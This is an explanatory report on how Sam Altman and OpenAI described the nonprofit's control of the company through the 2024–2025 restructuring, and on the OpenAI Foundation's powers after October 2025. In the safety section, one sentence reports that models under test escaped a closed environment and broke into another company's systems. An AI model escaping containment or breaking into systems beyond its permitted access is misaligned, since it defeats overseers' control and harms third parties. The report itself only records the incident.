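# Sam Altman's statements on nonprofit control during OpenAI's 2024–2025 restructuring

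## The nonprofit's original control and the December 2024 plan to end it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, as a charity in 2015. When it later needed investors, it created a for-profit company under the charity's control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end that control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it completed a different restructuring that left the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with defined powers over the business. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke about the charity throughout this period. Much of the confusion about what he promised comes from treating the charity's survival and its control of the company as the same question.

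### A company underneath a charity

For its first few years OpenAI was a research lab with no product or revenue. Its stated goal was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) put at $137 million in cash plus computing credits. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that progress depended on enormous amounts of computing power. They estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost about $10 billion, more than donors would provide. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

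In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a partnership that could take investors' money. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and share the profits without managing anything. The nonprofit's board therefore had management-level control, meaning power over the for-profit's business itself and not just a say in who sat on another board. OpenAI later added layers beneath the nonprofit. By September 2024, according to *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024), the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled the for-profit that Microsoft and others were funding.

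OpenAI also agreed a maximum return with each investor. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. A first-round investor who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only directors with no stake in the company could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

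The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and the technology would from then on fall outside Microsoft's licences, according to an OpenAI web page cited in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) cited a report that the Microsoft contract also tied AGI to a profit target of at least $100 billion in returns to investors.

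Altman presented all this to the US Senate in May 2023 as a set of safeguards. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the later restructuring, quotes his testimony that the for-profit was "fully controlled by the Nonprofit", that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors", and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Six months after testifying, in an interview for Axios' *Altman* (2023), he called better governance the new board's "highest priority". Whether a nonprofit should keep controlling OpenAI was now one of the open questions.

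In November 2023, four directors used the board's power to remove Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, with Microsoft's help, and a new board replaced the old one. ABC News' *OpenAI looks to shift away from nonprofit roots* covers research by the tax scholar Ellen Aprill and her co-authors, who saw the episode as evidence that the nonprofit's board might not be meaningfully in charge, however carefully lawyers had designed the structure. Altman thought the board had answered to too few people. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he said that directors of most companies answer to shareholders, whereas the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone".

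### "Will continue to exist"

In September 2024 Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI would move away from nonprofit control, probably in 2025, according to two people familiar with the exchange who spoke to Hays. In a statement for the same article, OpenAI's spokesperson said, "The non-profit is core to our mission and will continue to exist."

The spokesperson's sentence about the nonprofit's survival and Altman's reported remark about control can both be true. A charity can exist, own large amounts of stock and give away large amounts of money without the power to hold back a product or dismiss a chief executive.

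Two weeks later, at a technology conference in Turin, Altman publicly confirmed only that "we have been thinking about" a restructuring. ABC News reported that OpenAI repeated its statement that the nonprofit would continue to exist the same day. Details of the likely deal were leaking by then, and Fortune (2024) relayed a Reuters report that the nonprofit would stay intact and receive a minority stake in the for-profit, which with ordinary shares would carry a minority of the votes.

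### The post of December 27

OpenAI announced the plan on December 27, 2024, in a post titled "Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission". The post is signed "OpenAI" and does not carry Altman's name, so its wording is evidence of the company's position and only indirectly of his.

The plan had three parts. The first was to turn OpenAI's for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary stock. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. It can pay out profits like any other company. The balancing duty is fairly loose. In Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*, the law professor Jens Dammann pointed out that with a very broad public benefit "you can always defend every decision".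 OpenAI's public benefit was to be its mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which is very broad.

The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old for-profit for shares in the new one, at a value that independent financial advisers would set. OpenAI expected this to produce "one of the best resourced non-profits in history".

Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire its own leaders and staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". The post's subtitle promised "a stronger non-profit", but the nonprofit would be stronger financially, not in its control of OpenAI. Hays (2024), in *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company*, likewise interpreted the plan as keeping a version of the nonprofit without its controlling role.

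OpenAI gave several reasons for the plan. It needed more capital than it had imagined. Investors were willing to provide it, but at this scale they would "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The existing structure did not let the board "directly consider" what OpenAI's financiers wanted. It also left the nonprofit unable to "easily do more than control the for-profit". This last reason is odd because Altman had told the Senate the year before how much that control mattered.

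Former staff objected within a day. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags": OpenAI had not explained how it would distribute voting rights, and he worried that a rich, separate charity would give the PBC room to become a "normal company". He wanted the mission to bind the PBC itself, because decisions about pricing and safety are made there. Jan Leike, who had left for the rival lab Anthropic in May 2024 after criticising OpenAI's safety practices, wrote that the charity's planned grants for health care, education and science were "much less ambitious" than making AGI go well for everyone. He suggested that the nonprofit should at least fund AI governance, safety research and help for workers whom AI displaces.

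The Decoder reported both objections without any direct reply from OpenAI, which also did not respond to Engadget's requests for comment in the following weeks. OpenAI came closest to an answer in the post itself, where it wrote that the PBC would have the mission as its public benefit and that the company's success would fund the charity. This slightly addresses Leike's worry, since the mission would still appear in a charter, but it does not answer Brundage's question about votes.

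Ten former employees signed Not for Private Gain the following April, alongside law professors, economists and AI researchers. Not for Private Gain supports Leike's point with the analogy of a nonprofit devoted to the safe use of nuclear technology that controls the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sells that control to a company to fund other good causes. It argues that no price would leave the nonprofit better able to do its job. Michael Dorff, a corporate law professor at UCLA who also signed, had made a legal version of the argument to Engadget: a nonprofit's assets must stay dedicated to its purpose, and control was one of those assets. This was a matter for the attorneys general, and OpenAI was already talking to regulators in both states, as Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*.

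### Musk's bid, and a "millstone"

On February 10, 2025, news broke that a group of investors led by Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and was suing to stop the restructuring. Altman replied on X with "No thank you" and offered a tenth of that amount, $9.74 billion, for Twitter, which Musk had bought and renamed X. Musk called him a "swindler", according to Fortune (2025). Two months earlier, Altman had told the Free Press that "we do not sit there and throw tomatoes back and forth on Twitter", as Lake (2024) reported in *Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a 'bully' who enjoys getting into fights*.

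Altman's joke rejected Musk's bid but did not commit OpenAI to leaving the nonprofit in control, and the December plan still stood. The bid was still awkward for that plan, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems*. The nonprofit had no obligation to sell to Musk, but under the plan the for-profit would have to compensate it in order to become independent, and Engadget judged that Musk was probably trying to raise that price. OpenAI's post had put no separate value on control. The nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interest for stock of fair value, and *Not for Private Gain* objected that on those terms it might receive nothing for giving up control of the business.

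In early 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked Altman why OpenAI had been a nonprofit. He answered: "Because we thought we were going to be a research lab." Asked whether the nonprofit had become a millstone around the company's neck, and whether he would do it differently if he could start again, Altman said, "Of course we would have set it up differently", had they known then what they knew now. By that account, the nonprofit was an accident of not having a business plan, but in 2017 he had described it as a deliberate choice. Not for Private Gain also reproduces that earlier explanation, that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

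Altman did not promise in any of these remarks, from September 2024 through the spring of 2025, that the nonprofit would keep control. The assurance that the nonprofit would survive came from OpenAI's spokesperson and the December post. Altman reportedly addressed control directly at the September staff meeting, where he said that the nonprofit's control would end.

### Did the money require it?

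OpenAI needed capital, and investors had attached conditions to it. If OpenAI failed to restructure within two years, the $6.6 billion it raised in October 2024 would turn into debt. A later round led by SoftBank required a restructuring by the end of 2025. It is less clear what kind of restructuring investors required, because the sources describe different conditions. Engadget, relying on a press account of the deal documents, said the condition on the $6.6 billion was that the for-profit be freed from the nonprofit's control. In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI said investors were protecting themselves in case it "fails to simplify its capital structure".

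The case for simplifying is easiest to make about the profit caps. Ordinary stock rises in value with the company without limit, while a capped interest stops paying at a figure negotiated years ago, and an investor has to work out how that affects the value of everyone else's claims. Dorff was unconvinced, telling Engadget that a 100-fold return is exceptional and that the idea that a cap at that level keeps investors away "seems rich to me". It was also reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. But the 100-fold figure applied only to the first round, and OpenAI had expected lower caps for later investors, so Dorff's remark doesn't establish what cap someone investing billions in 2024 would have faced. It is quite plausible that such investors wanted ordinary stock.

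The need for capital was a decent argument for removing the caps on investors' returns but a weak one for ending the nonprofit's control, because neither issuing ordinary stock nor becoming a PBC requires the nonprofit to give up control. Many companies sell conventional shares to the public while a founder keeps most of the votes, and Altman had mentioned "super voting shares" to Fridman. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) treated becoming a PBC, which puts no limit on what investors can make, and gaining independence from the nonprofit's board as separate parts of his original plan. When OpenAI (2025) announced in May that it would go ahead with the PBC and leave the nonprofit in control, Axios reckoned that the company could still keep the tens of billions that depended on a restructuring, provided it met the deadlines. Today, according to OpenAI's *Our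 structure*, all its stockholders own the same type of traditional stock and the Foundation appoints the company's directors.

Investors may well have disliked the control too. The November 2023 firing had shown that a handful of directors who owed investors nothing could remove the chief executive without warning, and Hays reported that insiders had expected a change of structure ever since. OpenAI's post does not mention the firing. It comes closest when it complains that the board could not "directly consider" the interests of the people financing the mission. Not for Private Gain answered that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the charitable purpose, and was barred only from favouring investors at the expense of that purpose. If the letter is right about the law, OpenAI was asking to remove the restriction that Altman had described to the Senate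 as a safeguard. The letter asked the two attorneys general to find out what had changed between May 2023 and September 2024.

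## The May 2025 reversal and Altman's letter to employees

The two attorneys general could demand an answer because OpenAI was a charity. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they stray from its purpose, so the states supervise it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI published its plan eleven weeks later. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, investigated separately under his powers over nonprofits and their assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block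 OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025).

### The case against the December plan

*Not for Private Gain* relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the purpose exceeds the charity's legal powers, and *Not for Private Gain* argued that this is so even if directors with no personal stake approve the action. It argued that giving up control of a leading AI company posed such a threat.

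They also pointed out that the plan would reduce the attorneys general's power. Bonta and Jennings could supervise the nonprofit's board, so their authority extended to the business as long as that board ran it. Under the December plan, they would oversee only a charity that made grants. Shareholders alone could then sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and shareholders have a financial reason to want directors to put profit first.

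OpenAI's main defence of the plan was that it had to compete with rivals that could offer investors and recruits ordinary stock. The signatories replied that competing matters to a charity only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first. They doubted this, citing reports of rushed safety testing and a broken promise to give 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power to its AGI safety team. They thought OpenAI differed from other labs mainly in its legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove.

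Twelve former employees took a similar argument to court. On April 11, 2025, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal judge to accept their brief in Musk's lawsuit, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. They wrote that removing the nonprofit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The court refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then at hand, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, so the refusal was not a ruling on whether the former employees were right.

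A coalition of California charities and labour groups, which wanted more than continued nonprofit control, first wrote to Bonta in January, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025). On April 9, about 60 members followed with a formal petition, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of having already let charitable assets go to private profit. They wanted those assets properly valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. Bonta's office declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

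### What Altman wrote

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI published a short note signed by Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's board chair, followed by a longer letter from Altman to employees. Most of Altman's letter is about putting AI in everyone's hands. He listed three aims for a new structure: to raise enough money to serve everybody (by his estimate, hundreds of billions of dollars now and perhaps trillions eventually), to make the nonprofit the largest and most effective in history, and to deliver beneficial AGI.

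Altman discussed nonprofit control after the three aims, not as one of them. He wrote that the decision to keep it was made "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with" the attorneys general's offices. He said OpenAI "is today a nonprofit that oversees and controls the for-profit" and added, "That will not change." He did not define control, specify how many votes the nonprofit would have, or say whether it could dismiss anyone.

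He was more concrete about the rest of the plan, which was mostly the December plan again.

| | Structure in early 2025 | December 2024 plan | May 5, 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit | The PBC's own board | The nonprofit, by means not yet stated |
| Legal form of the business | Limited liability company | PBC | PBC |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary stock, with no word on the caps | Ordinary stock, no caps |
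| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit | Balance the mission against other interests | The same balance, unless the PBC's charter adds to it |

Altman wrote that the profit caps made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies. Competition is a decent reason to think the caps would rarely matter, since a company with strong rivals is less likely to earn its early backers a hundred times their money. But if the caps would rarely matter, those backers would gain little from their removal. The nonprofit, meanwhile, would be trading its claim on profits above the caps for a stake whose size OpenAI had not announced.

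Altman also called the change "not a sale", which mattered because of Musk's bid for the nonprofit. OpenAI's outside lawyers argued in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on May 15, that the bid had "no relevance" because control would not change hands.

Altman's letter was out of date in saying that PBCs had become the standard structure for "other AGI labs like Anthropic and X.ai". Anthropic was a PBC, but Musk's xAI, which started as one in 2023, gave up the status in May 2024, a year before the letter, according to Nevada records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. OpenAI's lawyers repeated the mistake to Bonta, as did O'Brien and Beaty (2025) in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. No charity controlled either lab, so the comparison supported the PBC form but had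 no bearing on nonprofit control.

### Why OpenAI changed course

Taylor gave nearly the same account of the decision as Altman and thanked both offices for "constructive dialogue". The Delaware Department of Justice was blunter in October 2025, when Jennings finished her review. It said OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The accounts are compatible, but Delaware's suggests that the board had to be pushed, while in OpenAI's it seems to have listened willingly. Both sides had reason to slant their accounts, since OpenAI still needed the two offices not to object and Jennings was announcing the result of a year's work.

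Jennings's May statement, which Axios reprinted, supports her version. Before she had any result to take credit for, she said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". Bonta's office called its review "an ongoing matter". (The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* wrongly reported that both offices had signed off on the new structure.) OpenAI had probably concluded that it could not get both offices to accept the December plan.

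Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, went further in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, advising readers to treat the line about the attorneys general as, in effect, an admission that the original plan was illegal. He also allowed that the board might finally have woken up. Jennings's account contains no finding of illegality and no threat to sue, so Mowshowitz's reading of that line goes beyond the public record.

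Altman apparently told reporters that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the change. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, relayed this with the comment "Sure." A judge had let some of Musk's claims proceed towards trial the week before, and it would be surprising if the board had ignored that entirely, though there is no direct evidence either way.

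Altman's own preference is harder to determine. He and Taylor both said the board had made the decision. Altman sat on that board, but we can't tell from his "we" how he voted or what he argued for. Eight months earlier he had reportedly told staff that nonprofit control would end, so either he had changed his mind or he was accepting something he would not have chosen.

His remarks to reporters on May 5 fit the second possibility a little better. O'Brien and Beaty reported him saying that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI did not want to be one, given its mission. He said the new plan was "well over the bar" for fundraising and that he was "happy not to have" money from investors who didn't care about the mission. Most of this is an argument that OpenAI could raise enough money under nonprofit control. His letter did not repeat the argument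 he made to the Senate in 2023, that this control keeps OpenAI focused on its mission. But he wrote the letter while two regulators were reviewing the plan, so it is weak evidence of his private opinion and doesn't show that he was reluctant.

### What investors had asked for

SoftBank's terms help explain why Altman sounded relaxed about money. The Japanese technology group agreed on March 31 to invest up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in April and up to $30 billion in December. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the December payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025, or in some circumstances early 2026. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays those with claims on its money. The condition was therefore about caps and shares, and SoftBank did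 not mention nonprofit control.

Oreskovic had understood the deal as requiring a fully for-profit company. The condition SoftBank published is narrower, although the full contract may contain more. As far as SoftBank disclosed, $20 billion depended on the December plan, but only on the part that OpenAI kept. OpenAI's lawyers gave Bonta a similar account, writing in the company's reply that many potential investors had stayed away because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". The May plan would address that complaint, which was about stock.

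SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025). Altman said the compromise worked well enough that investors were "happy to continue to fund us", as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Microsoft, which had invested or committed at least $13 billion, was still negotiating.

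Lovely, a journalist who had followed the restructuring closely, took the investors' calm as a sign that the nonprofit's remaining control was weak. He may be right, but investors who mainly wanted ordinary stock would have been calm anyway, because they were getting it.

### What "control" would mean

Taylor gave a few more details on the press call. The nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who would probably be the same people as its own board at first. He would not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be. Oreskovic asked whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's votes, and whether it would have any real say over day-to-day business.

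Critics disagreed about how much had changed. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the plan the status quo "with some changes around the margins", and thought the status quo had already failed. Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, still wanted the charitable assets in an independent public trust, according to the foundation's *News Round-Up*. The organisers of Not for Private Gain thought the changes were substantial. Their second letter to the attorneys general, dated May 12, called the new plan possibly "a step in the right direction" but explained why control over a PBC would be weaker.

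The organisers' main worry was the directors' legal duty. The existing company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". By default, a PBC's directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and the nonprofit cannot change that duty by choosing the directors. If the nonprofit fired directors for deciding that a profitable but risky product struck the right balance, their replacements would owe the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The organisers knew of no reported case in which anyone had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

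Control would also become less direct. As the sole manager, the nonprofit could fire executives itself. Tong (2025) singled out this power in *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan*. A controlling shareholder normally elects directors, votes on fundamental transactions and leaves the rest to the board. The attorneys general would lose any power that the nonprofit lost. The organisers asked for a PBC charter that put the mission first, and for either a nonprofit with the power to fire directors and executives or an independent body to enforce the duty.

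OpenAI's lawyers answered some of this on May 15, in a letter formally replying to the California coalition. "To be crystal clear", they wrote, the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It would also have to consent to any change of mission or sale of the company. This was much more specific than anything Altman had written. The lawyers also quoted his "That will not change" passage to Bonta, giving a regulator the same reassurance Altman had given employees.

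They accused the coalition of wrongly writing that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its core work. Lovely pointed out that this was OpenAI's public plan when the coalition filed its petition in April.

The lawyers confirmed the critics' fear that the PBC's directors would have the ordinary balancing duty, and they did not offer the nonprofit any power to dismiss executives or run operations. Yet they also wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today", and Taylor had called the plan "extremely close" to the existing structure. It was close in that the nonprofit would still choose the PBC's directors. But the nonprofit would lose its power to give the business orders itself, and would instead have to find directors who were willing and legally free to give them. Altman's statement "That will not change" is true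 only if "control" is defined broadly enough to cover both arrangements.

The nonprofit's relationship to the technology also looked likely to change. The lawyers promised it "access to" the PBC's intellectual property, which Lovely read as something like a licence. Altman had told the Senate that AGI itself was reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

Two of the organisers, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), returned to the subject in June, after seeing the lawyers' list of powers. In *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, they called the consent rights necessary but "far from sufficient". They warned that without a charter that put the mission first, the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". Jennings and Bonta were still reviewing the plan and could still insist on such a charter.

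## What the nonprofit can and cannot control since October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, in which investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock, and Altman explained the result in a livestream. The nonprofit was now the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group, the PBC that makes ChatGPT, sat beneath it. Altman described this as "nonprofit in control, public benefit corporation sits under it", according to MLex's *Altman lays out new OpenAI corporate structure following regulatory approval* (2025). He said the Foundation was "in control of where the board sits" and owned "a slice" of the company, and he hoped it would become "the biggest nonprofit ever". He also said OpenAI Group would be able to attract resources, according to NBC News' *A nonprofit on top, billions below*.

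Altman was describing the new structure. The board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", which implies that it was also in control under the old structure.

Three documents set out most of what the Foundation can do. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, is a contract in which OpenAI made commitments and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization. Neither side can end it alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection that depends on nearly the same commitments. The third document is OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's announcement did not give the attorneys general's conditions much prominence, as host Rob Wiblin remarked in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a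 podcast episode with Tyler Whitmer, an organiser of Not for Private Gain.

### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group's board through Class N stock, a class of shares that only it holds. The stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them by a vote of its own board. The Foundation keeps these rights for as long as it holds the stock, and only its own board can decide to give the stock up.

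The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on how much of the company it owns. After the recapitalization it had 26 percent of the stock and Microsoft had 27 percent. The owners of the other 74 percent cannot appoint any directors, so Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control". Oreskovic had asked in May whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's votes. They cannot dilute its power to appoint directors, however many ordinary shares OpenAI Group sells.

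Removals are different. Both attorneys general wrote of a "sole" power to appoint directors but only of a "power" to remove them. Under the certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). (Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* both described the removal power as the Foundation's alone.)

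Shareholders would find it hard to remove a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep. Removal requires 66.7 percent of the vote. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against, holders of about 90 percent of the other stock (66.7 ÷ 74) would have to vote for removal. Microsoft, with 27 percent, could block it by abstaining, because the other investors hold only 47 percent. Even with Microsoft's support, holders of about 84 percent of that remaining stock would have to agree. These figures would change if some shares carry more votes than others. The certificate provides for several classes of stock, including about 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (Donovan, 2025).

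OpenAI Group's board had nine members in September 2026. On a board that size, shareholders with two-thirds of the vote could remove three directors in a year. The Foundation would then name the successors, who could hold the same views, so outside investors can punish a director but not choose the replacement. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that investors would punish directors who seemed too attached to the mission.

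That risk is small while the Foundation has a large stake, but the stake can shrink. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated that it may have fallen to 22.3 percent after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that level, holders of about 86 percent of the outside stock could approve a removal without the Foundation. The Foundation can block a removal on its own only if it holds more than a third of all the stock.

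Class N stock also protects the people who already run OpenAI, since nearly everyone on the Foundation's board sits on the company's board too. In February 2025, a week after news of Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites that report and argues that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire the company's board does little for the mission and mostly strengthens those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

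### What the Foundation can no longer order

The Foundation has lost the nonprofit's management-level control. To get OpenAI Group to change its prices, for instance, it now has to appoint directors who are willing to change them.

Altman is also harder to fire than before. OpenAI Group's October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to agree before it can remove the chief executive, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert witness for Musk. On a nine-member board with Altman as the only employee, six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him. The Foundation could get around this by first replacing the company's directors, but most of them also sit on the Foundation's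 board.

### Safety and security

OpenAI Group's charter puts the mission first on safety and security issues, though critics had asked for it to do so on everything. On those issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This addresses the concern Not for Private Gain raised in May about a profitable but risky product. On other questions, directors may still consider profit, even where it conflicts with the mission. Not for Private Gain gave lobbying as an example.

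The Foundation also has direct power over safety through its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Under the California memorandum, OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, relies on such thresholds.

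The SSC's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, but this rule doesn't apply to the other members, and all three at the time of the recapitalization served on both the Foundation's and OpenAI Group's boards. The first chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they learn about safety. The overlap between the boards matters less on safety than on other issues, because both boards have to put the mission first when they make safety decisions. But the Foundation, whose stake in OpenAI Group was worth about $130 billion, will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly.

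The extent of the approval right is unclear. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the certificate does not define "safety and security decisions". The SSC's powers come partly from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on September 15, 2024, and partly from the contract with OpenAI Group. OpenAI had published neither document by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked for both.

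Wiblin suggested that if the committee can decide for itself what counts as safety, there is "almost no limit" to the constraints it could put on releases. That may be right, but the contract could define the term narrowly. The memorandum describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but outsiders don't know what that practice was.

It is also unclear whether the SSC can stop a training run or a dangerous internal test. Its oversight covers "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure either attorney general named is halting a release. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

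The Foundation must give Bonta's office advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, which implies that the Foundation's board can make such changes.

### Vetoes and supervision

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its certificate, sell the company or its material assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N stock, or create new stock that votes on the election of directors. It also needs approval to change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder. The rule on new voting stock exempts Class B common stock, which OpenAI Group can issue for acquisitions. Class B holders presumably vote only on removing directors, since only the Foundation appoints directors.

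The Foundation can use these vetoes to protect its position and refuse a sale, but not to direct the business. An ordinary product launch, a price rise or a contract for computing power needs no approval unless it raises a safety issue.

The Foundation must also give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or the move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gets similar notice, except about the headquarters. Bonta's notice period begins only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. He can use it to examine the proposal, with experts at the Foundation's expense if he wants them, and to go to court if he thinks the directors are abandoning the charity's purpose, but the memorandum gives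 him no veto over any of these changes.

The notice rule does not specifically mention the Foundation giving up its Class N stock, though that would probably count as a change of control. Along with the stock, the Foundation would lose all six vetoes and its right to appoint directors.

The attorneys general can also monitor OpenAI in more routine ways. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and members of a Foundation committee twice a year, and OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Bonta and Jennings also keep their ordinary authority over the charity, and could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission or if the SSC let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain thought they might supervise OpenAI more actively than before, because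 they now have regular meetings and specific promises to check. But they can supervise less of the business, since the Foundation controls less of it.

In May, OpenAI's lawyers promised the nonprofit "access to" the company's intellectual property without saying who would decide how much. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, models and staff it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

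### Would a stock-market listing change this?

In autumn 2025, Altman called a public listing the "most likely path" for OpenAI. On June 8, 2026, the company announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for one but had not decided on timing (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

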